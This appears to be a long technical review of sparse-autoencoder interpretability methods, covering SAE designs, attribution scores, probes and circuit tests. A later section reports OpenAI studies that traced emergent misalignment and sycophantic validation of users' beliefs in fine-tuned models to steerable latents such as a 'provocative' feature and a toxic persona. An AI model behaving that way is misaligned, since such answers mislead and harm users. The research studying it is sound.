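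Suppose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 0). An ordinary encoder that used these directions without a bias would give the latents values of 3 and 1.8, so both would fire. Matching pursuit gives the first latent a value of 3 and subtracts its contribution, which leaves a remainder of zero, so the second does not fire. Matching pursuit can still make mistakes when both concepts are present. If the activation is twice the first direction plus the second, which is (2.6, 0.8), it gives the latents values of 2.6 and 0.64 instead of 2 and 1.

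The team tested four SAE designs on artificial data with 20 concepts, made up of 11 parents and nine children (three of the parents had three children each). ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs avoided it in some runs, but gave siblings negative cosines that the true directions did not have. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the hierarchy and the similarity between siblings when that similarity was low or moderate, but at a sibling cosine of 0.9 it recovered only the hierarchy. The test was favourable to the matching-pursuit SAE, because the data had exactly the structure that its design assumes, and 20 concepts in 20 dimensions need no superposition.

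On four image models, the matching-pursuit SAE explained more variance than other designs with the same number of active latents. Its latents overlapped more than those of ordinary SAEs across the whole dictionary, but the ones active together overlapped less. The same was true in a small language model trained on children's stories. A low average cosine over the whole dictionary is therefore poor evidence that the latents active on a given input overlap little.

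These experiments measured reconstruction and geometry, not the effects of interventions. Matching pursuit can stop overlapping latents from firing together, but the language model's later layers don't use matching pursuit. In the example above, raising the first latent by 1 still raises the dot product with the second direction by 0.6. Costa and colleagues don't claim that their design is better in general, and they expect it to work less well for concepts without a hierarchy.

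### Building in a hierarchy

In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) introduced the H-SAE, which builds the hierarchy into the SAE. Each latent of a TopK SAE has its own small SAE, which runs only when that latent is active and adds at most one latent for a more specific concept. The direction for "corgi" is then the direction for "dog" plus a correction that applies only to dogs. In one H-SAE, a general latent for marriage had specific latents for divorce, engagement and marriage itself.

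This design requires siblings to overlap. In one version, each general latent has 16 specific ones whose directions lie in a space of only four dimensions. By the Welch bound, at least one pair must have a cosine of about 0.45 or more in absolute value. The overlap does little harm to reconstruction, because only one of the 16 can be active at a time.

Muchane and colleagues trained H-SAEs on a billion activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B. The H-SAEs reconstructed the activations better than TopK SAEs with the same number of general latents, as expected given their many extra directions. They also showed less absorption and less duplication between languages. When the team translated English sentences into French and compared the eight strongest latents on the final token, the two versions shared an average of 3.8 latents in the H-SAE and 3.1 in the TopK SAE.

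The H-SAE also has an orthogonality penalty, but it applies to the dot products between one general latent's encoder direction and another's decoder direction. This is closer to what matters for interference, because it compares the direction one latent reads with the direction another writes, and it allows decoder directions to overlap. But the model's later layers may read along different directions from the SAE's encoder. Muchane and colleagues are unsure whether the penalty makes latents easier to combine, though it does reduce the number that never fire.

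General and specific latents in an H-SAE are deliberately not modular, because ablating a general latent also switches off the specific latents attached to it. This is an advantage for "dog" and "corgi", since ablating "dog" can't leave "corgi" active without it. But the design can't ensure that the attached latents represent more specific versions of the general concept, and Grandien and colleagues found that in image models they often did not. In those cases, ablating the general latent could also remove something unrelated.

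## What does an attribution score over latents measure?

An attribution score estimates how much one chosen output would change if a particular latent changed. Whatever the geometry of an SAE, finding out what a latent does takes an intervention, and each intervention takes a separate run of the model. For a 100-token prompt with 40 active latents per token, ablating each active latent separately would take 4,000 runs. Attribution scores estimate all these effects from one forward and one backward pass. A score is closer to a causal measurement than a correlation is, but it depends heavily on the output chosen and the size of the change.

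### From an ablation to a gradient

Let M be the output of interest, such as the log-probability of "was" minus that of "is", as a function of the activation x at one layer. Changing latent i from zᵢ to zᵢ′ moves x by (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ. Let g be the gradient of M at x, which lists how fast M changes with each entry of x. Keeping only the first term of a Taylor expansion gives

M(x + (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ) − M(x) ≈ (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)(g · dᵢ)

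Ablating a latent sets zᵢ′ to 0, so the estimated change is −zᵢ(g · dᵢ). The latent's attribution is usually written with the opposite sign, as zᵢ(g · dᵢ), so that a positive score means the latent raised M. One backward pass gives g, and each latent then needs only a dot product.

In the toy SAE from the first section, x is (3, 2). The past-tense latent has activation 2.5 and direction (1, 0), and the sentiment latent has activation 1.5 and direction (0, 1). If g is (0.4, 0.1), their attributions are 1.0 and 0.15. The third latent is inactive, so its attribution is 0.

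Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) use this convention, based on the latent's own activation, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. For two matching prompts, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", zᵢ′ is the latent's value in the other prompt, and M is the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". For a single prompt, zᵢ′ is 0. They found the estimates accurate for most latents in Pythia-70M, but too low in the earliest layers. They used a version of these scores to select latents for subject–verb agreement, then set everything else to its average. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance.

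The other convention uses the projection of the whole activation vector onto the latent's direction. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, use it to look for latents behind unwanted behaviour in OpenAI's models. With x̄ for the average activation over many prompts, dᵢ of length 1, and M for the log-probability of a completion, the score is

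(g · dᵢ)((x − x̄) · dᵢ)

This projection-based score estimates the effect of returning the activation's component along dᵢ to its average, whichever latents produced that component. An inactive latent can therefore have a high score. In the toy example, the third latent contributes nothing to the reconstruction. Its direction is (−0.6, −0.8), its projection is −3.4 and g · d₃ is −0.32. With an average activation of zero, its score is 1.09, which is higher than the past-tense latent's score of 1.0 under the other convention. Someone checking a projection-based score should therefore reset the component along the direction, because ablating the latent is a different intervention.

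Both scores differ from the plain gradient, g · dᵢ. A large gradient means that raising the latent would change the output, even if the latent is inactive. Dupre la Tour and Mossing point out that attribution also requires the latent's direction to be present in the prompt, so it is better suited to explaining an output the model has already produced.

### Plateaus and large edits

The estimate assumes that the gradient stays the same throughout the edit. Suppose M is a probability given by the sigmoid 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), and one latent supplies all of s = 6. The probability is 0.998, and the curve there is nearly flat, with a gradient of 0.0025. The attribution is 6 × 0.0025 = 0.015. Ablating the latent lowers the probability to 0.5, a drop of 0.498, which is about 34 times the estimate. *SAGE* (2024) describes this as a problem of zero gradients.

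Integrated gradients reduce the problem by averaging the gradient over the path of the edit:

(zᵢ′ − zᵢ) × the average of g(x + t(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)dᵢ) · dᵢ for t from 0 to 1

With enough points along the path, this equals the actual effect of the edit, because adding up a function's slopes gives its total change. Marks and colleagues use ten points, which requires ten gradients instead of one. In the sigmoid example, ten evenly spaced values of s from 0 to 5.4 give an estimate of 0.57, which is about 15% too high instead of 97% too low. Using a separate path for each latent would take far more computation. Moving all the latents at a layer together avoids this, but the score for one latent then no longer equals the effect of changing it alone.

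Large edits are a problem even without a plateau. The largest part of the error is usually the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the edit and H contains the second derivatives of M. Doubling the edit doubles the estimate but quadruples this term. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute this term with one extra backward pass and add it to the estimate. They can also do this in several small steps. They compared the methods with actual interventions, mostly on attention heads rather than latents. The table shows the average error for the five components with the largest effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects:

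| Model and task | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, choosing the right name | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-410M, choosing the right name | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B, recalling facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, choosing the right name | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | Too slow to run |

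Integrated gradients removed most of the error on GPT-2 but only about a fifth of it on Gemma. The single-step correction made the estimates worse on Pythia-410M because the edits there were too large for a second-order formula. The ratio of the second-order term to the first-order estimate can help identify unreliable estimates. In the sigmoid example, the ratio is 3, which correctly indicates a problem, but adding the correction only raises the estimated drop from 0.015 to 0.059. Zhang and Wang also found that the curvature of the edited unit was almost uncorrelated with the curvature that mattered, because most of the curvature that mattered came from later layers. A latent with a linear decoder can therefore still have a badly wrong attribution.

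Attribution has an additional source of error when the chosen output is another latent. A TopK SAE at the next layer keeps only the latents with the highest scores, so a small edit can switch one on or off. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) zeroed single latents, which changed the set of active latents at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Standard attribution graphs treat that set as fixed. In one pair of SAEs for Pythia-70M, the standard graph's median error was 74% of the size of the true change in activations. Li cut the error to 12% by adding the predicted changes to every latent's score and then choosing the top k again. But when Li decoded the improved predictions and put them back into the model, they were a less accurate guide to its choice of verb form than the standard graph was. The latents that switched on or off represented a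 larger change than the one in the model's own activations.

### Why correlations do not fix an effect

Researchers often choose latents by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour, and then steer or ablate them. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, ask when the correlation could reveal the effect of the intervention. They define an intervention's attribution as its first-order effect averaged over prompts:

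α = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

Here H is the activation at every token after the first, F is the output, and Δ(H) is the edit. Steering applies the same edit in every prompt, while an ablation's edit depends on how strongly the latent fires.

In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a statistical importance test ranked first raised this only to 0.353. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter as large. The gradient predicted both changes closely. They chose this example after seeing the overall results, so it is only an illustration.

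Guo and colleagues prove that data from ordinary prompts generally cannot determine the effect of an intervention. Suppose every observed activation (x₁, x₂) has the form (a, 0) and the output is always a. The function that computes the output could be x₁, x₁ + 100x₂ or x₁ − 100x₂. All three give the same output on every observed prompt, so any correlation, statistical test or probe gives the same result for each of them. But adding (0, 1) to the activation changes the output by 0, 100 or −100, respectively. More prompts help only if they make the activations vary in the direction of the edit.

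The condition matters in their own experiments, which used groups of at most 11 prompts that shared a task, an answer and a length. Eleven points span at most ten dimensions, while the models' activation vectors have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions per token. Over 99.9% of a typical steering edit's length lay outside the space the prompts covered. A larger and more varied set of prompts might cover much more, so this figure is weak evidence about how well correlations would work on a large corpus. Anyone with access to the model's weights can also avoid the problem by running a backward pass, which gives the slope in every direction, including those the prompts don't cover.

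*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on probes that reached a similar conclusion. Researchers removed the information that a probe had found and measured the model's behaviour. How well a probe performed did not reliably indicate how much the model needed that information.

### Three sources of the gap

To compare a correlation with an intervention, one has to turn it into a prediction. Guo and colleagues fit a straight line that predicts the output from the activation's projection onto a latent's direction at the last token. The slope of this line is the probe coefficient. Multiplying it by the average change that an edit makes to the projection gives the probe's predicted effect, ρ. They prove that

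ρ − α = s + c − e

The term s arises when the output is a curved function of the activation, so that a line fitted across prompts has a different slope from the model's average local slope. The term c arises when the probe attributes the effect of one part of the activation to another part that varies with it. The term e arises when the output is more or less sensitive in the prompts that get a larger edit. It is zero for steering, because every prompt gets the same edit, but it can be large for ablations.

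Guo and colleagues give a small example of each. The last column below adds the average change in the output when one makes the edit in full:

| Activation | Output | Edit | Probe | Attribution | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| (X, X) | x₂ | Add 1 to the first coordinate | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

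The example with two coordinates matters most for latents. The coordinates are always equal, H = (X, X), and the output is the second one, F = x₂. A probe fitted to the first coordinate alone matches the output perfectly with a slope of 1, so it predicts that adding 1 to that coordinate will raise the output by 1. The actual effect is 0, because the edit changes the first coordinate without changing the second. The gradient of the output is (0, 1), so the first coordinate's attribution is correctly 0. Two latents that fire together, for example because they share a split concept, can mislead a probe in the same way.

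The last row shows why attribution shouldn't be treated as the actual effect. The attribution there is twice that effect, while the probe's prediction is exactly right. Attribution overestimates the effect because it uses the slope at 2, which is 1, but the curve flattens on the way down to 0. The row also shows why each activation must be multiplied by its slope before averaging. The average activation is 1 and the average slope is 0.5, so multiplying the averages would give −0.5 instead of the correct attribution of −1. In the experiments, the part of an ablation's attribution that multiplying the averages leaves out was larger than the part it keeps for 17% to 52% of latents, depending on the model.

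### How well attribution predicts interventions

Guo and colleagues tested attribution on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE for each model. They used eleven tasks, including capital cities, antonyms and arithmetic, and took the log-probability of the correct answer as the output. They chose latents with the importance test on 7,063 prompts and measured everything on 1,755 others.

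The median attribution for steering was 2.8% to 4.6% as large as the probe coefficient. Sampling noise in the coefficient could produce a small ratio even if the two were equal, but simulations of that case gave larger medians, 6.7% to 22.6%. The terms s and c were each about as large as the coefficient, so both the curvature and the correlated parts of the activation contributed to the gap. The coefficient and the attribution had opposite signs in 22% to 36% of cases, but this is weaker evidence because noise alone would have produced opposite signs even more often.

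For the ablations, the team switched off one latent at a time and compared the change in each prompt with the gradient's prediction and the probe's:

| Model | Correct sign, gradient | Correct sign, probe | Correlation with the effect, gradient | Correlation with the effect, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
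| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probe's 17% to 35% is worse than a coin toss in large part because of how the team scored it. The team counted a prediction of zero as a wrong sign, and the probe covers only the last token, so it predicts no change when a latent fires only on earlier tokens. Probes on averages over all tokens rarely had this problem, but they still had the opposite sign to the attribution in 16% to 54% of cases and predicted effects that were much too large. The gradient's advantage is therefore real, though a better probe would narrow it. On the Gemma models, the gradient also predicted the direction of an effect much better than its size.

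For steering, the attribution matched the measured effect almost perfectly when the edits were tiny. It was closer to the measured effect than the probe coefficient was in all 380 cases, but the edits changed the probability of the answer by less than 0.1% in the median case. A gradient should predict the effect of such a small step almost by definition, so larger steps are a better test. When the team moved the activation by a latent's largest observed activation, the measured effect differed from the attribution by more than half the attribution's size in 4% to 24% of cases. At five times the largest activation, this happened in 65% to 74% of cases. Mueller and colleagues set latents to five times their largest activation in their main steering experiments, so a first-order score would predict results like theirs poorly.

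The approximation may break down sooner than these figures suggest when researchers steer in only one direction, because their error includes the second-order term. The team removed that term by steering in both directions and taking half the difference between the two results. The term is the same for a positive and a negative edit, so it cancels in the subtraction.

The best latent to steer also depends on the size of the edit. With a step of one standard deviation, the latent with the largest attribution also had the largest steering effect per unit of change in all 28 combinations of model and task tested. This fell to 16 at the latent's largest activation and 5 at five times that. Random choice would have been right in about 3.

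Finally, the team chose sets of up to ten latents by various methods and ablated each set on new prompts. Sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. They also had larger effects than those chosen by the importance test in 23 combinations, but the average difference was not statistically clear. These results show that attribution finds latents that affect the answer, but not whether those latents are selective, because the team did not measure what else changed. Estimating selectivity from gradients would require a separate backward pass for each of the other concepts.

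Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that a latent's attribution cannot establish whether the latent is the only mechanism behind a behaviour, or whether it is necessary or sufficient for it. Suppose two latents are both at 1. If the output is ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1), both latents are necessary. Ablating either one lowers the output from 1 to 0, so each has an attribution of 1. If the output is instead the smaller of z₁ + z₂ and 1, either latent is sufficient. Ablating one changes nothing, so each has an attribution of 0, yet ablating both lowers the output from 1 to 0. In both cases, the attributions correctly predict the effect of ablating either latent alone. But someone who read a score of 0 as "not involved" would wrongly dismiss both latents that produce the output in the second case.

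### Attribution to a probe

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, reached a much less favourable result with GPT-2 Small. SHAP is a method based on Shapley values, which come from game theory. For latent j out of p latents, the Shapley value is

φⱼ = Σ_S (1/p) C(p − 1, |S|)⁻¹ [V(S ∪ {j}) − V(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other latents, V(S) is the output when only the latents in S are available, and C(p − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The formula averages what the latent adds over every order in which one could introduce the latents. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, point out that a variable can therefore get a positive Shapley value even if it adds nothing once the others are present. In both of the two-latent examples above, each latent has a Shapley value of 0.5, so the score does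 not distinguish a necessary latent from a redundant one.

Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes to classify film reviews as positive or negative, using latents from a layer 7 SAE that has 32,768 in total. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 of the latents. They then applied SHAP, integrated gradients, and a simpler gradient method to both probes. For the linear probe, all three methods give identical scores as a matter of algebra. For the neural network, the rank correlations between the methods were 0.42 to 0.80.

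To measure real effects, they steered each of the 116 latents and recorded the change in GPT-2's score for "wonderful" minus its score for "awful". The three methods' scores for the neural network had rank correlations of only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of these effects. Correlations with the effects' direction were between −0.16 and −0.03, none statistically significant. When they repeated the analysis with ten random draws of 20 latents, no correlation remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

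The scores probably failed to predict direction, at least for the linear probe, because they were averaged over many reviews. A latent's score in one review is the probe's weight for that latent times the difference between its activation in that review and its average activation in 100 background reviews. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged this score over 2,000 other reviews. Both sets are random samples of the same data, so the average difference should be close to zero and its sign is mostly due to chance. The probe's weights alone had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the effects. Scores for individual reviews predicted direction better than the averaged scores did, but their correlations were still only about 0.1.

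Xie and Al-Moubayed also made known changes to reviews, either adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence or deleting the only emotional word from a sentence. They tested whether the scores could distinguish latents whose activation had changed from randomly chosen ones. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a changed latent scores higher than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is chance. AUROC was 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions. GPT-2's own scores moved in the expected direction for 77% of the deletions, so the deletions did affect the model. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many latents. Another likely reason is that a latent that has become inactive contributes little to the remaining sentence, so a method that measures contributions has little to measure.

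The two studies differ mainly in which output the scores describe. Guo and colleagues took the gradient of the model's own output and measured how an intervention changed that same output, whereas Xie and Al-Moubayed computed scores for a probe and compared them with changes in GPT-2's choice of words. A probe can use any latent correlated with positive reviews, whether or not GPT-2 uses it to choose between "wonderful" and "awful". The SHAP scores are therefore closer to the probe coefficients in Guo and colleagues' comparison than to the gradient attributions, and both studies found that probes were poor guides to interventions.

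The scores were also less closely matched to the interventions in the SHAP study. Guo and colleagues computed a separate score for each prompt and for the exact edit they made, while Xie and Al-Moubayed mostly averaged scores over reviews and compared them with the effects of a standard steering step. The SHAP scores for the neural network described the last token, and their correlation with effect size was higher when only that token was steered (0.28) than when every token was (0.21).

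The SHAP study is therefore weak evidence against attribution to a model's own output, but good evidence that agreement between methods is not enough to validate a score. Three methods that accurately describe the same probe should agree. In the example with two equal coordinates, all three would give the first coordinate full credit for the probe's output, even though changing that coordinate would not affect the model's output.

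## How should attribution be read when latents split or blend concepts?

Even if each attribution score exactly matched the change in output from removing its latent, the scores could still mislead, because they measure the effects of latents, while the question is usually about concepts. When several latents share a concept, or one latent blends several concepts, the ranking of the latents can differ a lot from the ranking of the concepts.

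### One concept, three latents

In one example, a concept has direction c, of length 1, and is present at strength 1 in every prompt. The output is the dot product of the activation with c, so removing the concept lowers the output by 1.0. An SAE splits the concept among three latents. Each fires in a third of the prompts, and each decoder direction has a cosine of 0.9 with c. The two conventions for attribution give wrong results in opposite ways.

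With an average activation of zero, each latent's projection-based score is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 in every prompt, because the gradient and the activation each have a component of 0.9 along the latent's direction. Each score is correct, since removing the activation's component along any one of these directions lowers the output from 1 to 0.19. But the three scores add up to 2.43, more than twice the concept's total effect, because the directions overlap and the scores include much of the same activation more than once.

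The other convention uses the latent's own activation. If the one latent that fires has an activation of 0.9, which gives the best reconstruction along its direction, it scores 0.81 in that prompt and the other two score 0. Averaged over all prompts, each latent scores 0.27. A second concept worth only 0.4 would rank above all three if it had its own latent. If the SAE had split the first concept into two latents, each would have averaged 0.405 and ranked above the second concept. The ranking therefore depends on how finely the SAE divided the concept.

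Knowing which latents belong together solves both problems. One can simply add the activation-based scores, which gives 0.81, with the other 0.19 in the reconstruction error. Projections need a joint score:

g · P(x − x̄), where P = S(SᵀS)⁻¹Sᵀ

The columns of S are the group's decoder directions, and P projects onto the space they span. If the parts of the three directions perpendicular to c sum to zero, that space contains c, and the joint score is exactly 1.0.

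Absorption causes a similar disagreement between attribution by activation and attribution by projection. In the earlier example, the token "short" had the activation a + b, where a represents "starts with S" and b represents "short". After full absorption, the S latent does not fire, and the "short" latent fires at √2 along (a + b)/√2. If the output depends only on a, attribution by activation gives the "short" latent a score of 1 and the S latent a score of 0, while attribution by projection gives both a score of 1.

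Splitting is common enough to affect real rankings of latents. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a latent that was active on all of them. They found none, and latents became less general as the dictionary grew. Averaging scores over those prompts would understate the importance of every latent that helps produce the word, because each is active on only some of them.

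### Latents that can replace each other

A redundant latent can get no credit at all, as in the previous section's example of two latents that are each sufficient for the output. The table compares that case with the one in which both are necessary, using more measurements and again with both latents at 1:

| Measurement | Either is enough: min(1, z₁ + z₂) | Both are needed: ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
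| Gradient attribution of each latent | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, moving both latents together | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| Drop after removing one | 0 | 1 |
| Drop after removing both | 1 | 1 |
| Rise after restoring one, starting with both removed | 1 | 0 |
| Drop after setting one to −1 | 1 | 1 |

Gradient attribution and single ablation agree in both columns, so comparing them would not reveal the redundancy. Integrated gradients find the latents if both change together, but give the same scores whether the latents are redundant or jointly required. Telling these cases apart requires either comparing the effect of removing one latent with that of removing both, or restoring one by itself.

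Testing every pair of latents for redundancy is impractical because the 4,000 active latents in a 100-token prompt form about 8 million pairs, and redundancy can involve more than two latents. Researchers therefore need a shortlist, such as latents with similar decoder directions or similar effects on later layers.

The replacement may also be inactive at first. Suppose a later latent computes ReLU(1 − z₁), and the output is the sum of the two. While z₁ is 1, the later latent is inactive and its activation-based score is 0. Ablating z₁ raises the later latent to 1, so the output doesn't change. Ameisen and colleagues mention this kind of self-correction as one reason why ablations may not match predictions. They also suggest searching for inactive latents that are "one ablation away" from being active. Ablating z₁ again while holding any such latents at zero would show how much they had compensated.

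### What a blended latent's score measures

A blended latent's score is a total, and different contributions can produce the same total. Suppose a latent for blue squares has the direction (a + b)/√2, where a now stands for blue and b for square, and it fires at √2. Its score is

z(g · d) = g · a + g · b

The first term is the contribution of the colour and the second that of the shape.

| What the output depends on | Colour | Shape | Latent's score |
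|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Colour raises it, shape lowers it | 1 | −1 | 0 |

A score of 1 is evidence that the latent's direction as a whole raised this output in this prompt, but not that the model used the shape or the combination named in the label. A score of 0 is even easier to misread. In the last row, removing the latent changes nothing, even though removing either concept alone would change the output by 1.

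Dividing a blended latent's attribution score among its concepts requires a direction for each concept, which the score does not provide. These directions could come from probes, or from a meta-SAE if the parts it finds match the concepts. One can then remove one concept's direction from the latent's decoder direction and repeat the ablation, as Chanin and colleagues did with the first-letter direction in the "short" latent. Another check is to compare pairs of prompts that differ in only one of the concepts, which does not depend on having found the right directions.

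*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". One of the latents involved fires on text about law and government in Texas. Only its connection to Texas matters for this prompt, but in other prompts only its connection to law might matter. A high average attribution score over many prompts could therefore combine effects of Texas in some prompts with effects of law in others.

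### OpenAI's search for the causes of misbehaviour

In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing used attribution to find latents behind two kinds of misbehaviour in OpenAI's models. The first model learned to give inaccurate health information during fine-tuning, then became misaligned more broadly. For this model, they collected 35 pairs of completions, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer to the same prompt. They collected 148 pairs for the second model, which sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it shouldn't have.

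For each pair, they subtracted each latent's attribution for the good completion from its attribution for the bad one, then averaged the differences over all pairs. This removes much of the attribution that comes from whatever the two completions share, such as their topic. They kept the 100 latents with the largest average difference. For comparison, they also took the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, aligned model.

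They checked both lists by steering. They suppressed each latent in the misaligned model to see whether the behaviour became rarer, and raised it in an aligned model to see whether the behaviour appeared. In both case studies, the attribution list contained more latents that changed the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. This is good evidence that the method finds influential directions, because steering is a separate measurement from the score. It is weaker evidence that attribution itself is better than activation, because the attribution list came from comparing good and bad completions from one model, while the activation list came from comparing two models. A fairer baseline would be the difference in activation between the same good and bad completions.

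The same latent ranked first by attribution in both studies. It also steered an aligned model towards each behaviour more strongly than any other latent on either list, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. These are presumably percentage points, since the first aligned model showed no misalignment before steering. The tokens its direction promotes most include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". It activates most on political arguments and emotional commentary, and steering with it produces aggressive, extreme writing. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature.

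The steering results show, surprisingly, that one direction can produce both behaviours, but they do not prove that a single concept underlies them. If one part of the direction caused misalignment and another part caused excessive validation, the latent would rank first in both studies even though the behaviours had no concept in common. Steering with each part separately would test this, provided someone could find the parts.

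A second possibility is that the latent makes the model's writing more extreme in general. The shared concept would then be a style of writing rather than a specific tendency to misbehave. A grader might count an over-the-top answer as misaligned in one study and as undesirable validation in the other. To check, one could measure how the latent affects behaviours unrelated to misalignment or validation, and whether the model can still give calm but misaligned answers when the latent is suppressed.

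The projection-based score measures the effect of a direction, so other latents with similar directions will also score highly, and the top 100 may contain several versions of one concept. The number of latents on the list that can steer a behaviour is therefore not a count of separate causes.

### One score for many behaviours

Latents that affect the same measure of misbehaviour can represent different concepts. In an earlier OpenAI study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code and compared the activations of 2.1 million latents before and after. They steered with the 1,000 latents whose average activation had risen most, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. One of these represented a toxic persona, and several represented kinds of sarcasm.

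The team checked whether the sarcasm latents were copies of one concept. Their decoder directions were much more similar to one another than those of random latents, but not the same. Steering is more informative here. The table shows the percentage of answers with each problem when the team steered the original GPT-4o with one latent, and the range for four models fine-tuned on obviously wrong advice:

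| Behaviour | Toxic persona | Sarcastic advice | Sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in fiction | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment overall | 57 | 43 | 38 | 23 | 56–62 |
| Illegal recommendations | 54 | 76 | 43 | 78 | 95–96 |
| Factual errors | 0 | 0 | 22 | 18 | 84–92 |
| Satirical or absurd answers | 1 | 18 | 39 | 59 | 4–14 |

The four latents are not interchangeable, although their overall scores make them look like stronger and weaker versions of the same thing. In the other rows, the toxic persona latent never caused factual errors and almost never caused absurd answers, whereas "sarcasm in fiction" caused absurd answers more than half the time. For these outputs, it would be a mistake to treat the latents as pieces of one concept.

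No single latent reproduced the behaviour of the fine-tuned models either. The toxic persona latent came close on the overall score, but none of the ten latents raised the rate of factual errors above 22%, compared with at least 84% in the fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning must have changed something else. The "provocative" latent could also affect some behaviours much more than others, and two overall scores would not show this.

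### Testing whole circuits

Some researchers test a whole set of latents at once instead of relying on single ones. Marks and colleagues build sparse feature circuits, in which each node is a latent, or an SAE's reconstruction error, at a particular place in the network. The edges are estimates of how much one node affects another. The errors account for 1% to 15% of the variance in their SAEs. Including them as nodes keeps whatever the latents miss in the circuit, even if nobody can interpret it.

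To test a circuit C, they set every node outside it to its average value and measure how much of the model's performance remains:

faithfulness of C = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the average output, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every node at its average. The second test does the opposite of the first, replacing the circuit's own nodes and keeping everything else. If the circuit includes every important node, the first test should give 1 and the second 0.

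The second test can detect redundancy. Take the earlier case in which either of two latents is enough, but use zero instead of the average. A circuit containing only the first latent has a faithfulness of 1 and looks complete. But the rest of the model also scores 1, because it contains the second latent. If the circuit contains both latents, the rest of the model scores 0. The test can therefore show that something is missing from the circuit, but not which latent it is.

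For subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, removing only a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated the model's performance, even with all the reconstruction errors left in place. This is strong evidence that those nodes were jointly necessary. Marks and colleagues had to remove hundreds of neurons to get the same effect, although *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neuron circuits can also be sparse.

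Circuits small enough to read explain much less. To examine one case by hand, the team kept only nodes with an average effect above 0.1, which left 86 nodes and a faithfulness of 0.21. A threshold on average effects can also exclude the latents that share a split concept. If four similar latents each contribute 0.3 in a different quarter of the prompts, each averages only 0.075, so all four are dropped.

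The team's best evidence about a group of latents comes from a classifier that had learned the wrong concept. They trained it to tell professors from nurses using biographies in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it could rely on gender instead of profession. Its circuit had 67 latents. The researchers read examples for each, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and ablated those together. They then tested the classifier on biographies with equal numbers of men and women in each profession:

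| Version | Accuracy for profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy for the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After ablating the 55 latents | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After further training | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |

Agreement with gender fell almost to chance, while accuracy for profession rose. The intervention was therefore selective between these two concepts, and it did not require anyone to decide how many latents should represent gender. The result does not show that each of the 55 latents represents gender, because some may have had no effect and others may have mattered only in combination.

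### Attribution graphs and hand-made groups

Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how a model produces one output for one prompt. They use latents from a cross-layer transcoder instead of an SAE. A transcoder predicts a layer's output, whereas an SAE reconstructs an activation. In the cross-layer version, each latent can contribute to several later layers. The graph connects active latents to one another and to the output, with extra nodes for the transcoder's errors.

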